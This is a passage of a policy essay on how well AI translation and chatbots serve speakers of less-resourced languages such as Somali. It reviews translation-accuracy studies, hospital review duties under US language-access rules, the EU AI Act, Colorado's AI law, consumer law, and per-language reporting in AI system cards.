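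The evidence for other languages is thinner. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. The tools' average scores were 3.79, 3.60 and 3.50 out of 5, respectively. The clearest difference was in Albanian, where ChatGPT scored 3.75 and Google Translate 3.19. Professional translators found potentially harmful errors in the output of Copilot and Google Translate but none in ChatGPT's.

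None of the three tools produced a potentially harmful translation in Vietnamese, although the Seattle tool had made serious errors in 41% of its Vietnamese sections. This difference may not show rapid progress, because Wu and colleagues used only four short sets of instructions and had one translator grade each language. Their study was published in April 2026, but the tools date from September 2024 and are now more than two years old.

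*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more languages. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translated 22 medical documents into eight languages, including Tagalog and Haitian Creole, which have little text online. A model then translated each text back into English, and software scored how close the result was in meaning to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. No bilingual person graded the translations. The average score was 0.952 for Tagalog and Haitian Creole and 0.948 for the four languages with plenty of text online, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

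This is encouraging, particularly for Haitian Creole, where an earlier study found that ChatGPT and Google Translate made significantly more serious errors than professionals. But back-translation is a weak test of safety. A sentence that says "three times a day" instead of "twice a day" is still very close in overall meaning, so the error would barely change the score.

Back-translation also seems to favor literal translations. When the researchers translated professional translations back into English, these scored 0.92 to 0.94, while Claude's translations scored 0.987. Much of that gap probably exists because professionals rephrase things for the reader, which makes the original wording harder to recover, rather than because Claude translates better. On a different measure, which compared the models' output with professional translations, the low-resource languages did score significantly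 lower (0.837 against 0.879). In Tagalog, the models left 68% of English medical terms untranslated. Many Tagalog speakers use such terms, but back-translation can't show whether a particular patient would understand them.

In *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), human graders still found a gap between human and language-model translations of 100 medical texts in Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. The human versions averaged 4.53 out of 5 for medical accuracy and the model's 4.18, with a larger gap for fluency (4.33 against 3.86). These differences are far smaller than the Seattle tool's in Somali, but they exceed the margin of 0.2 that the Seattle team had been willing to accept. The model was only slightly more likely to handle a text badly if the human translators had also handled it badly. A hospital therefore can't rely on its translators' sense of which documents are difficult when predicting where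 a model will go wrong.

Spanish does well in all these recent studies, but the ranking of the other languages varies. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, describes a 2025 study by Kong and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each got more than 90% of Chinese sentences right. Both did worse in Russian, at about 89% and 80% respectively. *ChatGPT May Improve Access to Language-Concordant Care* found the reverse: its Russian translations were usable and its Mandarin ones were unreliable. The two studies used different texts and graders, and the graders in the second were dermatologists. A hospital that relied on only one of these studies could easily trust machine translation in the wrong language.

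Newer models have probably narrowed the differences between languages, perhaps by a lot, but none of these newer studies covers Somali. For a hospital with Somali patients, the most relevant result is still the 92% figure, which comes from a tool the hospital might no longer choose.

### What review costs

The main objection to checking every translation is the delay. Martos and colleagues report that a hospital can sometimes get a professional translation within 90 to 120 minutes, but that it more commonly takes several days, by which time the child is at home. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language.

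Staff shortages explain much of the delay. Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues write in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* (2025) that many health systems have too few translators to meet demand, and that outside agencies can be slower and harder to supervise. Carreras Tartak and colleagues note that clinicians who can't get a translation in time often use Google Translate on their own. A strict rule for the hospital's official tool may therefore increase the use of an unofficial one, which leaves no record to check.

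The 8% figure mainly reflects how badly hospitals did when they depended on people to write each translation, so it doesn't show that the review rule is to blame. Reviewing a good draft should be faster than translating from scratch. Lopez and colleagues suggest that a model draft each translation as soon as staff request it, so that the translator can open the draft in the patient's record and correct it.

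How much time this saves depends on the draft. Lopez and colleagues warn that a bad draft can take longer to fix than a new translation would take to write. With a tool like the one in Seattle, a Somali translator would have to correct nearly every section and might as well start again, while a Spanish translator would change little. The rule therefore takes the least work to follow in the languages where it prevents the fewest errors, and Somali-speaking families, who need the check most, would still wait the longest.

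Hospitals could avoid some of the delay without a change in the law. Of the 34 Seattle instructions, 27 consisted entirely of standard templates, and the real share of standard text may be even higher because the researchers skipped repeats of the same template. A hospital can have a professional translate each template once, check the translation carefully and use it for years. Translators would then only have to handle the notes that doctors write for individual patients. If those can't be ready in time, a telephone interpreter can go through the English sheet with the parent before the family leaves, though the parent won't have a written translation to reread at home.

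Sometimes an unchecked translation is the only written help available in a patient's language. Whether it is better than an English sheet depends on how bad its errors are. A mother who can't read the English sheet knows that she doesn't have the information, so she may ask a neighbour or call the ward. If she has a fluent Somali sheet with the wrong dose, she has no reason to call. *Beyond translation* notes that patients often find even imperfect AI interpreting reassuring, while clinicians worry about errors. That reassurance is useful when the translation is mostly right, but it makes a bad translation more dangerous.

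### What reviewers miss

A human check is also less reliable than it appears if the reviewer is in a hurry. Lopez and colleagues argue that people come to rely on a model's drafts and stop evaluating them properly. They propose that the software occasionally require translators to justify leaving a sentence unchanged. Their explanation is plausible, but they do not measure how often reviewers of medical translations miss errors, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

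Better models could make translation errors harder for reviewers to catch. The Seattle tool's Somali scored 2.08 out of 5 for fluency, so a reviewer would have seen at a glance that something was wrong. To find a wrong number in a fluent draft, the translator has to compare it with the English line by line, which takes much of the time that the draft was supposed to save. After 50 error-free drafts in a row, few people would read the next one as carefully as the first.

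Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts contain a serious error. A careful reviewer who catches nine of them lets one bad sheet through, while a rushed reviewer who catches only five lets five through. The families who get those five sheets may be worse off than if nobody had checked, because the hospital now presents the text as reviewed and has dropped any warning about machine translation.

The regulation requires a review but doesn't specify how long it should take or what the reviewer must compare. A hospital that gives its translator two minutes per sheet could claim to comply until a serious error came to light. The hospital could test its reviews by adding a few known errors to drafts and counting how many the translators catch, provided that it removes the rest before a family sees them.

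### Courts and asylum claims

Section 92.201 applies only to health care. For other organisations that receive federal money, including many state courts, there is older, non-binding advice. *Introduction to translation technology*, a federal guide, quotes a Justice Department committee that in 2021 advised organisations to have a human translator proofread any machine-translated web content containing vital information before posting it. Like the health-care rule, this advice depends on the stakes and not the language. It covers websites, but not witness statements or court orders. The department's 2025 memo, which encouraged machine translation, did not specify when a person should check the result.

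Short, simple sentences can matter a great deal in legal settings. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver whether he could search the car. The tool produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" A federal court ruled that the driver had not validly consented and excluded the drugs the trooper had found. The translation was into Spanish, the language in which such tools do best, and the English contained no technical terms. A rule exempting Spanish from human review because of its low error rate would have exempted this sentence.

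Asylum claims carry a different danger. Officials look for inconsistencies to decide whether an applicant is telling the truth, so a translation error can make an honest applicant seem to be lying. In *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims*, an article for the news site Rest of World, Deck (2023) describes a Pashto-speaking woman whose claim a US court had rejected because her written application did not match her interviews. She had told interviewers she went through a particular event alone, but the written statement suggested that others were with her. A translator later reviewed the documents and found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

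An error like this is hard to notice. "We" fits into a story about fleeing a country, and the applicant can't read her English statement. A judge who sees the mismatch has little reason to suspect the software. A nurse or pharmacist might question an odd dose, but the other people who read an asylum file may treat the error as evidence that the applicant lied.

US immigration courts require a person to take responsibility for translated evidence. Anyone who submits a document in another language must attach an English translation and a signed statement in which the translator certifies their competence and the translation's accuracy. The requirement covers every document, whatever its stakes or language, so it is broader than the hospital rule. But the signature doesn't show whether the translator wrote the text or skimmed a machine's draft, and a volunteer helping dozens of applicants may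 well just skim.

### Should the rule depend on the language?

The argument for treating languages differently is that human checks should go where they prevent the most harm. In Seattle, serious errors were no more common in the machine's Spanish sections than in the professionals', but nearly every Somali section the machine translated had one. If Spanish instructions could go out without review, most of the families who now leave with an English sheet would get instructions they can read that day, and the hospital could spend the savings on Somali. Lopez and colleagues suggest a version of this approach, in which hospitals first use machine drafts for languages and documents on which they have tested well, such as routine Spanish discharge summaries, and leave harder ones, such as Korean consent forms for surgery, to human translators. They also want HHS to specify acceptable error rates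 and when a hospital may use a model without review.

Money saved on checking Spanish translations would help Somali speakers less than it might seem. A Spanish translator can't check Somali, so the deployer would have to use the money to hire Somali translators, and for some languages there may be few qualified translators to hire.

A low error rate can also produce many errors in a common language. Suppose the children's hospital sends home six Spanish-speaking families a day and one Somali-speaking family a week, all with unreviewed sheets from the Seattle tool. At the rates in the study, about 500 Spanish sheets and 50 Somali sheets a year would contain a clinically impactful error. Professional translators would have made such errors in roughly 250 of the Spanish sheets, so a check would not remove them all. But dropping the check in Spanish could still harm more families than dropping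 it in Somali, even though each Somali family faces a much greater risk.

The best argument against exempting translations from human review by language is that the language alone is not enough to judge a translation's reliability. The conflicting results for Chinese and Russian show how easily the ranking of languages can change with the model, the text and the graders. A list of safe languages in a federal regulation would be out of date within months and could take years to amend. It might also exempt Spanish translations from a weak tool while requiring review of Vietnamese translations from an excellent one.

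An exemption would make more sense if a hospital had to earn it for a particular model, language and type of document, and lost it when the model changed. The present rule should still apply to everything else, because a missing check can lead to an injury, which is worse than the delay from an unnecessary one. A hospital could still send routine Spanish instructions immediately if it had good evidence that the machine translations were as safe as a professional's. The Seattle tool would not have qualified even in Spanish, since it missed the researchers' own margin on fluency and, narrowly, on meaning. Claude's Spanish translations might have qualified, but Carreras Tartak and colleagues did not compare them with professional ones.

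## Do these duties reach AI companies and the businesses that use their models?

A Somali-speaking mother who wants to know how much paracetamol to give her son could ask her hospital's assistant or a free chatbot, and the same model might produce both answers. US language-access law protects her when she uses the hospital's assistant but generally not when she uses the chatbot, because most of it applies only to organisations that take public money. Other laws cover private companies, but few of them deal with how well a system works in a given language, and some of the most relevant had not taken effect by December 2026.

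### Who the US duties bind

The Section 1557 rules, which require hospitals to provide meaningful access, bind recipients of federal health money. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) counts grants, loans and subsidies as federal assistance but excludes procurement contracts, so an AI company would not become a recipient by selling a chatbot to HHS. Selling to a hospital would not normally make the company a recipient either, even if the hospital paid out of its Medicaid income.

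| Who answers the mother's question | Do the Section 1557 language duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Children's hospital that takes Medicaid | Yes |
| Online clinic that bills Medicaid | Yes, and they cover its chatbot |
| AI company that sells the hospital its model | Generally not |
| Symptom app that lives on advertising | Generally not |
| General chatbot | Generally not |

The duties of the symptom app's deployer don't depend on how much medical advice the app gives, though it may give more in a day than the clinic gives in a year.

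The Americans with Disabilities Act binds private businesses that serve the public, whether or not they receive federal money, but no general federal law does the same for language. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act comes closer. It bars businesses from discriminating based on primary language, but it does not require them to provide services in languages other than English beyond what other laws require. A company could therefore violate the act by turning away a customer because she speaks Somali, but probably not by serving her badly in Somali.

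### What a hospital can pass to its vendor

A hospital keeps its legal duty when it buys its assistant from a vendor. To receive federal money, it must give a formal assurance that it will comply with Section 1557. If a parent complained, HHS would investigate the hospital. The hospital must also write its own language-access procedures and train the staff who deal with patients. A vendor can help with this work, but the hospital can't answer a complaint by blaming the vendor.

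A contract can still require the vendor to supply qualified translators to review Somali discharge sheets, share its test results for Somali, and pay the hospital's costs if the system falls short of a promised accuracy. Perhaps the most useful term would be a duty to warn the hospital before changing the model, since a good Somali result for one model is weak evidence that the next will do well. Negotiating a contract can also reveal limits early, such as Seattle Children's inability to adapt its translation tool to Somali.

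Compensation is a limited protection, because a hospital whose vendor agrees to cover its legal costs loses less when a Somali answer injures a child, and so has less reason to check the answers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will void some agreements of this kind from January 2027. Neither a developer nor a deployer will be able to use a contract to escape liability for its own unlawful discrimination in important automated decisions, such as who gets health care or housing. The law exempts hospitals from most of its provisions, but the list of exemptions doesn't include this ban, so the ban may apply to them too.

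A large hospital can negotiate these terms, while a small clinic will probably have to accept the vendor's standard ones. If the vendor won't share its test results for Somali, the clinic has to run its own tests, pay a translator or not offer the system in Somali.

### Tools that support clinical decisions

Section 92.210 of the federal Section 1557 regulations deals directly with software that influences care. It prohibits hospitals and other recipients from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tools they use to support clinical decisions. Since 1 May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, national origin or certain other traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The rule was still in force in July 2026, and HHS's changes to its Title VI regulations that month did not amend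 it.

If the children's hospital uses AI to sort parents' messages by urgency, that AI is a decision support tool, because a nurse relies on its rating to choose whom to call first. An assistant that only explains discharge instructions probably isn't one, since clinicians have already made the clinical decisions. It could become one if it started rating worrying messages and passing them to the nurse.

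The rule does not fit language gaps well. The regulations define national origin to include linguistic characteristics, so a field marked "preferred language: Somali" could count as an input that measures national origin. But a sorting tool without such a field can still miss urgent Somali messages because the model processes Somali poorly. The duty to look for risky tools might not apply to that tool, even though the danger is greater.

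The general ban on discrimination has no such limit, but it has become harder to use. The specific prohibitions in the Section 1557 rules come from HHS's Title VI regulations, which no longer ban discriminatory effects. A hospital that keeps using a tool despite its poor results in Somali is not necessarily discriminating on purpose. In any case, section 92.210 binds the hospital, not the company that made the tool.

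### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act binds providers and deployers whether or not they take public money. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, and the AI in some medical devices. A chatbot that explains how to apply for housing aid, or one that only explains discharge instructions, would usually fall outside this group.

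Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups on whom the provider intends it to be used. The Act does not specifically require results by language, so a provider might publish only a single average. But a provider that sells a benefits system for use with Somali-speaking applicants would struggle to justify omitting their results.

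Deployers must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. If the instructions limit the system to German, French and English, an agency that uses it on Somali forms is not following them. If they don't mention languages, the agency has much less guidance on which languages it can use the system for.

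These high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but in May EU bodies agreed to delay them until December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions the delay as part of a wider retreat from AI regulation.

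Some transparency duties did start on 2 August 2026. *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (Angene, 2026) describes the duties to label deepfakes and certain AI-written publications. Providers must also make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. This rule entitles a Somali speaker in Stockholm to know that a machine is answering, but not that its Somali is unreliable.

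Companies that provide general-purpose models have a separate duty to document their models' capabilities and limitations for businesses that build on them. Serious weakness in Somali is surely a limitation, but the Act does not require a score for each language. A provider could probably comply with a general warning that performance varies, which would do little to help a hospital choose between two models.

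### What remains of Colorado's AI law

Colorado's first AI law came unusually close to treating a language gap as discrimination. The 2024 act made limited English proficiency a protected trait and required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against unlawful differences in treatment or impact. It never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

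Colorado's new act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the requirement to assess a system's impact, according to Goodwin. The act still addresses limited English only in its rule on notices, which must be reasonably accessible to people with limited English. If a landlord rejects a Somali speaker's application partly because of an automated score, he must explain within 30 days what role the score played and how to ask for a human review. That explanation must be reasonably accessible to her, but the act doesn't require the landlord to find out whether the system misread her Somali documents.

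The act also excludes many situations in which a language gap does damage. It doesn't cover chatbots that give information, as long as nobody intends them for important decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. It also doesn't cover tools that people use only to translate information for human review. Suppose a city chatbot wrongly tells a Somali speaker that she earns too much for rent assistance, and she never applies. Nobody has made a decision about her, so the act gives her no right to a notice or a review.

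Colorado's AI law mostly exempts hospitals and the vendors that serve them, but they must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies and explain automated decisions about financial assistance. For discharge instructions, the federal rules on language access therefore still matter far more than the state law.

Developers and deployers can still face claims under the state's older anti-discrimination laws when an automated tool influences an important decision. Those laws protect national origin and ancestry but do not list limited English, so a Somali speaker would have to connect the tool's weaker performance in Somali to a protected trait.

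The state is still writing the detailed rules. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require notices in the languages a company ordinarily uses for its web pages, contracts and other public information. The duty would therefore depend on which languages the company chooses to use, not on which languages its customers speak. A landlord who advertises flats in Somali would have to explain rejections in Somali, while one who works only in English might argue that English notices are enough.

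The same draft implements a separate Colorado law on chatbot safety. It requires operators to use scientifically tested methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't specify that the methods must have been tested in the user's language. A chatbot could use a well-established English questionnaire and still fail to recognise a crisis described in Somali.

Colorado published a revised draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses have too little time to comply and that the state has not estimated the costs. The attorney general has offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw finds too vague to plan around. Somali speakers have a different reason to worry about this offer, because a bad Somali notice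 is seldom intentional. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy group EPIC criticises the act's many exemptions and notes that only the attorney general can enforce it.

### When a company claims to support a language

Consumer law already applies to most AI companies, because it covers the claims businesses make about their products. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool had been built for academic writing and was right only 53% of the time on ordinary text. The FTC's order bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. A translation app that advertised its Spanish accuracy as if it applied to Somali would have much the same problem.

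"Supports Somali" is harder to test than "98% accurate" because it might mean that the menus are in Somali, that the system accepts Somali text, or that its answers are good enough to use. The legal standard is how a reasonable customer would understand the claim. Customers would probably expect reliable answers about medicines from an app that checks whether two medicines are safe together, but they might expect less from a general chatbot that lists 100 languages.

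A company can also avoid the problem by making no promises about a language. Many chatbots will answer in Somali when a user writes in it, even if no advertisement mentions the language. Leaving out important information can also be deceptive, but the FTC does not seem to have brought a case about a language gap, so it is unclear how far that principle applies.

Two older consumer rules impose duties on businesses based on the language they use with customers. In California, a business that negotiates certain contracts mainly in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean generally has to give the customer a translation before they sign. In the EU, a trader that deals with a customer in a language foreign to the trader's country may not then provide after-sales service only in another language, unless it clearly warned the customer before the sale. Both rules reflect the idea that a business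 creates expectations when it deals with someone in their language, though neither sets a standard for AI output.

### Reporting by language under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act shows that a law can make private companies report their performance by language. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language and what linguistic expertise those moderators have. The platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each language.

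The staffing figures have differed widely by language. In its first report, from autumn 2023, the social network X listed 2,294 moderators whose primary language was English, 81 for German and one each for Dutch and Polish. In May 2024 the European Commission noted that X's next report showed almost 20% fewer moderators and coverage of seven EU languages, down from eleven. The Commission then demanded internal documents about the cuts. Without the reports, outsiders would have had trouble discovering that X had reduced its language coverage.

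The accuracy figures have been less informative, partly because companies initially chose their own measures. Some used how often they reversed a decision after an appeal. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 100 posts in each of two languages, and 40 people appeal successfully in one but only five in the other. By that measure, the platform would look far more accurate in the second language. Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, similarly warn about comparing the success of appeals, since speakers of some languages may be less aware that they can appeal. The Commission has since introduced a common template, starting with data from July 2025, which should make reports easier to compare but won't reveal errors that nobody challenges.

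The reporting duty also covers languages according to official status rather than need, so it includes Maltese and Irish but not Somali, Arabic or Turkish, which many people in the EU speak. A similar duty for AI companies would do more good if it covered the languages people use with their products. Companies would also have to measure the quality of answers, since the present duty mainly concerns how platforms moderate users' posts.

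### The argument from reliance

The law doesn't require most consumer AI to work well in any particular language, so much depends on whether companies owe users more than the law requires. A company that puts Somali in its language menu invites people to rely on its Somali answers, which is one reason to think it does owe them more. The museum study of machine translation suggested that people often rely on a translation even when they can't check it. The company can have a Somali speaker check its answers.

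Negligence law contains a similar idea. In most of the United States, a passer-by has no general duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who starts to help must take reasonable care. One reason is that the injured person, or others nearby, may stop looking for other help. A fluent answer about paracetamol can have the same effect if the mother would otherwise have called a nurse.

A first check can be simple. In *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice*, Han, Richardson and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to translate 442 existing medical licensing exam questions and gave them to four models. Accuracy was lower than on the English and Chinese originals, by 0.7% in Portuguese, 4.6% in Hindi, 7.2% in Bengali and 10.3% in Arabic. These models are now old, and bad translations may explain some of the lost accuracy, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. But if a small academic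 team can find such a gap, a company with millions of users can look for one. Han and colleagues also recommend publishing results regularly.

A company that advertises a health app in Somali clearly invites Somali speakers to rely on it, while a company whose general model happens to answer in Somali has hardly invited anyone. But the lack of an invitation becomes a weaker excuse as the company learns how people use its product. If its records show thousands of Somali conversations about children's medicines every week, the company knows that people rely on the answers, whatever languages it advertises.

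A free general chatbot still differs from a hospital, which has taken responsibility for the child's care, has his records and can arrange an interpreter. The chatbot company may not know whether the user is a worried parent or a novelist, and it can't test every possible use in every language. These are good reasons to expect less of the company, but it can reasonably be expected to test the most common questions that could lead to injury. Whether the service is free matters less, because a wrong dose is equally dangerous either way.

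A company could also reply that it has no duty to offer anyone a chatbot. On the reliance argument, that is correct, because if it has never offered a chatbot in Somali, no Somali speaker has relied on one. But a company that chooses to offer a product still has a duty to take care with it, just as a restaurant that chooses to serve fish should make sure the fish is safe.

The more worrying objection is that strict duties would lead companies to drop small languages. Suppose proper checks cost $20,000 a year for each language. That is one cent per user for a language with 2 million users, but $10 per user for one with 2,000. A company that earns little from each user might well drop the second language, and some people would lose a useful tool. There seems to be little direct evidence on how often this would happen with AI. The risk is serious enough to count against identical requirements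 for every product, but it would be smaller if providers tested common tasks once and shared the results with all their customers.

### The argument from equal participation

Awkwardly, the reliance argument implies that a company that ignores Somali owes Somali speakers nothing, while one that tries to serve them takes on a duty. In *It's a Global Village (If You Speak the Right Language)*, Mor (2025) avoids this problem by treating exclusion itself as an injustice.

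Mor builds on the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who argues that justice requires social arrangements that let everyone take part in social life as peers. To do so, people need a fair share of resources (distribution), equal respect for their group (recognition) and a fair say in political life (representation). Mor argues that speakers of most languages lack all three in the digital world. For example, they benefit less from language models and are more exposed to wrongful penalties when governments and platforms use systems that misread their languages.

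Mor rejects the term "low-resource language" because it makes the shortage of data sound like a neutral fact and hides the political and economic choices behind it. Mor prefers "digitally marginalized language". The criticism has some force, since wealth and institutions explain much of why Dutch has more data than Somali. But the older term is still useful to a hospital, which needs to know that data is scarce even if it had no part in causing the shortage.

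By the same argument, a language gap can matter even when no single answer causes an injury. If English speakers can use AI to write job applications, study for exams and understand official letters, while Somali speakers get noticeably worse help with all three, the disadvantages add up. Testing only for dangerous medical errors would not detect this.

Even if Somali speakers have a just claim to take part in digital life as equals, it doesn't follow that a particular company, such as the maker of a recipe app, must provide their share. Governments can pay for text collections and tests that every developer can use. No small company could afford to produce these for thousands of languages. Mor draws on international human rights law to assign duties to governments and responsibilities to AI companies. That division is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much any one company owes.

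If a few chatbots become the normal way to look for work or deal with public offices, the companies that run them will have real influence over who can take part in work and public life. Their responsibility will then be closer to a telephone company's than a recipe app's. But equal participation doesn't always favour the strictest standard. An imperfect Somali chatbot might help someone write a job application she couldn't otherwise have written, so the same argument can support offering it. Whether a company wrongs its users by withdrawing such a service is a separate question.

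Mukherjee and Mathew argue that platforms usually invest in the languages with the most users, and should instead look at what people in each language community are able to do with the service. To decide where improvements should come first, they propose ranking communities by vulnerability, such as exposure to conflict, and by service impact, which combines how much people rely on the platform with how badly it serves them. The proposal is for content moderation, but a chatbot company could use the same idea.

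Their criticism applies more to counting users than to maximising welfare, because a small language can offer larger gains for the same effort. If each person asks one question, cutting errors from 20 to 10 per 100 answers for 10,000 Somali speakers prevents 1,000 errors. Cutting them from 5 to 4.9 per 100 for a million Spanish speakers prevents the same number. If the Somali improvement is cheaper, a company that cares only about the total number of errors should make it first. The formula can't settle every choice, though, because Mukherjee and Mathew don't specify how to weigh vulnerability against reliance.

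### Dividing the work between provider and deployer

Providers and deployers should each be responsible mainly for what they can find out and change. The provider can retrain the model, test it on common tasks in many languages, and warn customers about known weaknesses. The deployer chooses the task, writes the instructions, knows which languages its users speak, and decides whether a person checks the output. A provider can't know that a hospital will ask its model about feeding tubes in Somali, and the hospital can't repair the model if the answers are bad.

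Colorado's new act applies a similar principle to discrimination claims, dividing fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed to the violation. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, marketed or otherwise provided for. This approach would also give sensible results for language gaps more generally. If a provider clearly warns that it has not tested its model in Somali and a hospital uses it for Somali dosing advice anyway, most of the fault lies with the hospital. If the provider advertised reliable medical Somali without testing it, the provider deserves much more of the blame.

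There is often a third company between the model's developer and the hospital, such as a firm that builds a discharge app on the developer's model and sells it to hospitals. The Colorado Department of Law draft would require such firms to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on, though only for systems that the act covers. Hospitals need language test results passed on in the same way. Otherwise the developer may know that the model is weak in Somali, but the hospital won't find out because the app company never asked. An AI company that runs its own chatbot is both developer and deployer, so it owes users both the testing and the care in deployment.

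### From public services to general chatbots

The duty should be strongest for public services such as hospitals, benefits offices and courts, because people often can't go elsewhere and a mistake can harm their health or deprive them of their home or liberty. These services owe every language group they serve information accurate enough for the purpose, and access to a person when the AI isn't good enough. A city benefits office owes this to its Somali-speaking applicants even if federal law no longer clearly requires it.

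A company that sells AI to doctors, lawyers or caseworkers can normally count on them to catch some mistakes, but that safeguard weakens when the professional doesn't speak the client's language. For example, a doctor who doesn't speak Somali can't check the AI's English notes against a conversation in Somali. The company therefore owes her evidence of how well the tool works in Somali, and she owes the patient an interpreter if the evidence is poor or missing.

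Makers of general chatbots can have a lighter duty, because people use these chatbots for so many purposes and often have alternatives. They should still be honest about which languages work well, and should test the most common dangerous uses in every language that they advertise or that many people use. They do not have to make low-stakes uses, such as writing poetry, work equally well in Somali and English. But a company's duty should grow with what it invites people to do. If it adds a health service to its chatbot and promotes it to Somali-speaking parents, that service should meet the standard of a professional medical tool, even if the rest of the chatbot stays the same.

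## What should users be told about a weaker language?

AI companies describe language gaps mainly in technical documents for developers. A Somali-speaking mother who asks a hospital's AI assistant about her son's medicine is unlikely to read these documents and would get little help from them. Test scores for each language help developers choose a model, but she needs to know whether to act on the dose on her screen and whom to ask if she shouldn't.

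### What AI companies publish

Anthropic's table of exam scores gives developers a starting point in 15 languages. OpenAI has also published scores by language, but its recent system cards include fewer of them than some older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) included tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. On one test, the small model GPT-4o mini scored 93.9 in English, 58.5 in Hausa, 42.7 in Amharic and 37.4 in Northern Sotho. Anyone planning to use it in Northern Sotho could see from these scores that it performed far worse than in English. OpenAI also acknowledged that tests in such languages needed much more work, and shared the translated questions for others to use.

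The later GPT-5 card covered 13 languages, according to Slator, a news site about the translation industry. OpenAI had professionals translate a general-knowledge exam and described the model's language understanding as "generally on par" with existing models. That comparison helps a developer decide whether to upgrade. To judge whether the model is good enough in Yoruba, the developer needs its Yoruba score, because the new model could be on par with an old one that was also poor.

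The contents lists of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) include no section on languages. The Instant card does have a section called "Inclusivity", which compares how the model treats users with typically male and typically female names. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports health results without splitting them by language. Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on a test of tasks that clinicians might give it, up from 60.5 for an earlier model. A hospital can reasonably conclude from these scores that Astra is better at medicine than the earlier model, but it can't tell how well Astra handles medical tasks in Somali.

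OpenAI also checks Astra's factual accuracy on conversations where users of earlier models flagged an error. This is a sensible way to find hard cases, but it probably misses many errors in weaker languages, since people can only flag mistakes they notice.

Some developers are more specific about languages. Cohere Labs states that its Aya Expanse models cover 23 languages. For its earlier Aya model, which covered 101, it had people judge answers to harmful requests before and after safety training. *The Multilingual Divide*, which several Cohere Labs researchers co-wrote, reports that the training cut harmful answers by 78% to 89%. The paper also cites the French developer Mistral as an example of inconsistent disclosure among providers, since Mistral claimed to support only a handful of languages even though multilingual users relied heavily on its models.

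A list of supported languages also may not show which ones a company has tested, since it can translate its menus into a language without testing the answers in it. Both GPT-5.5 cards link to a list of the languages ChatGPT supports, and the link leads to a help page about changing the app's language setting.

Companies translate some of what they publish. The Hindi version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement introduces the model as the most intelligent in the world and lists its mathematics scores. The Javanese web page for OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* has Javanese labels around English text. Two pages in different languages don't establish a general pattern, but they show how a user could read about a model's strengths in her own language and find its test results only in English.

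### Proposals for fuller reporting

Peppin and colleagues want governments to encourage providers to report which languages each family of models covers and how well it performs in each. They also recommend reviewing published safety reports to record which languages have safety measures and which have none. When they wrote in 2025, even listing a model's languages was not standard practice.

The word "supported" has no settled meaning. Models are trained on web text that contains scraps of many languages, so a model may answer in a language its developers never planned for. Peppin and colleagues think it more useful to know how much deliberate work developers put into a language and how the model did on tests of quality and safety. Governments could then run their own tests in the languages a provider claims to cover.

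The proposal has a loophole, as the Mistral example suggests. If providers have to report only on the languages they claim to support, they can easily report less by claiming fewer, and people will go on using the others. Basing the list on use would be better. A provider that sees many thousands of Somali conversations a month should publish Somali results or say plainly that it has none.

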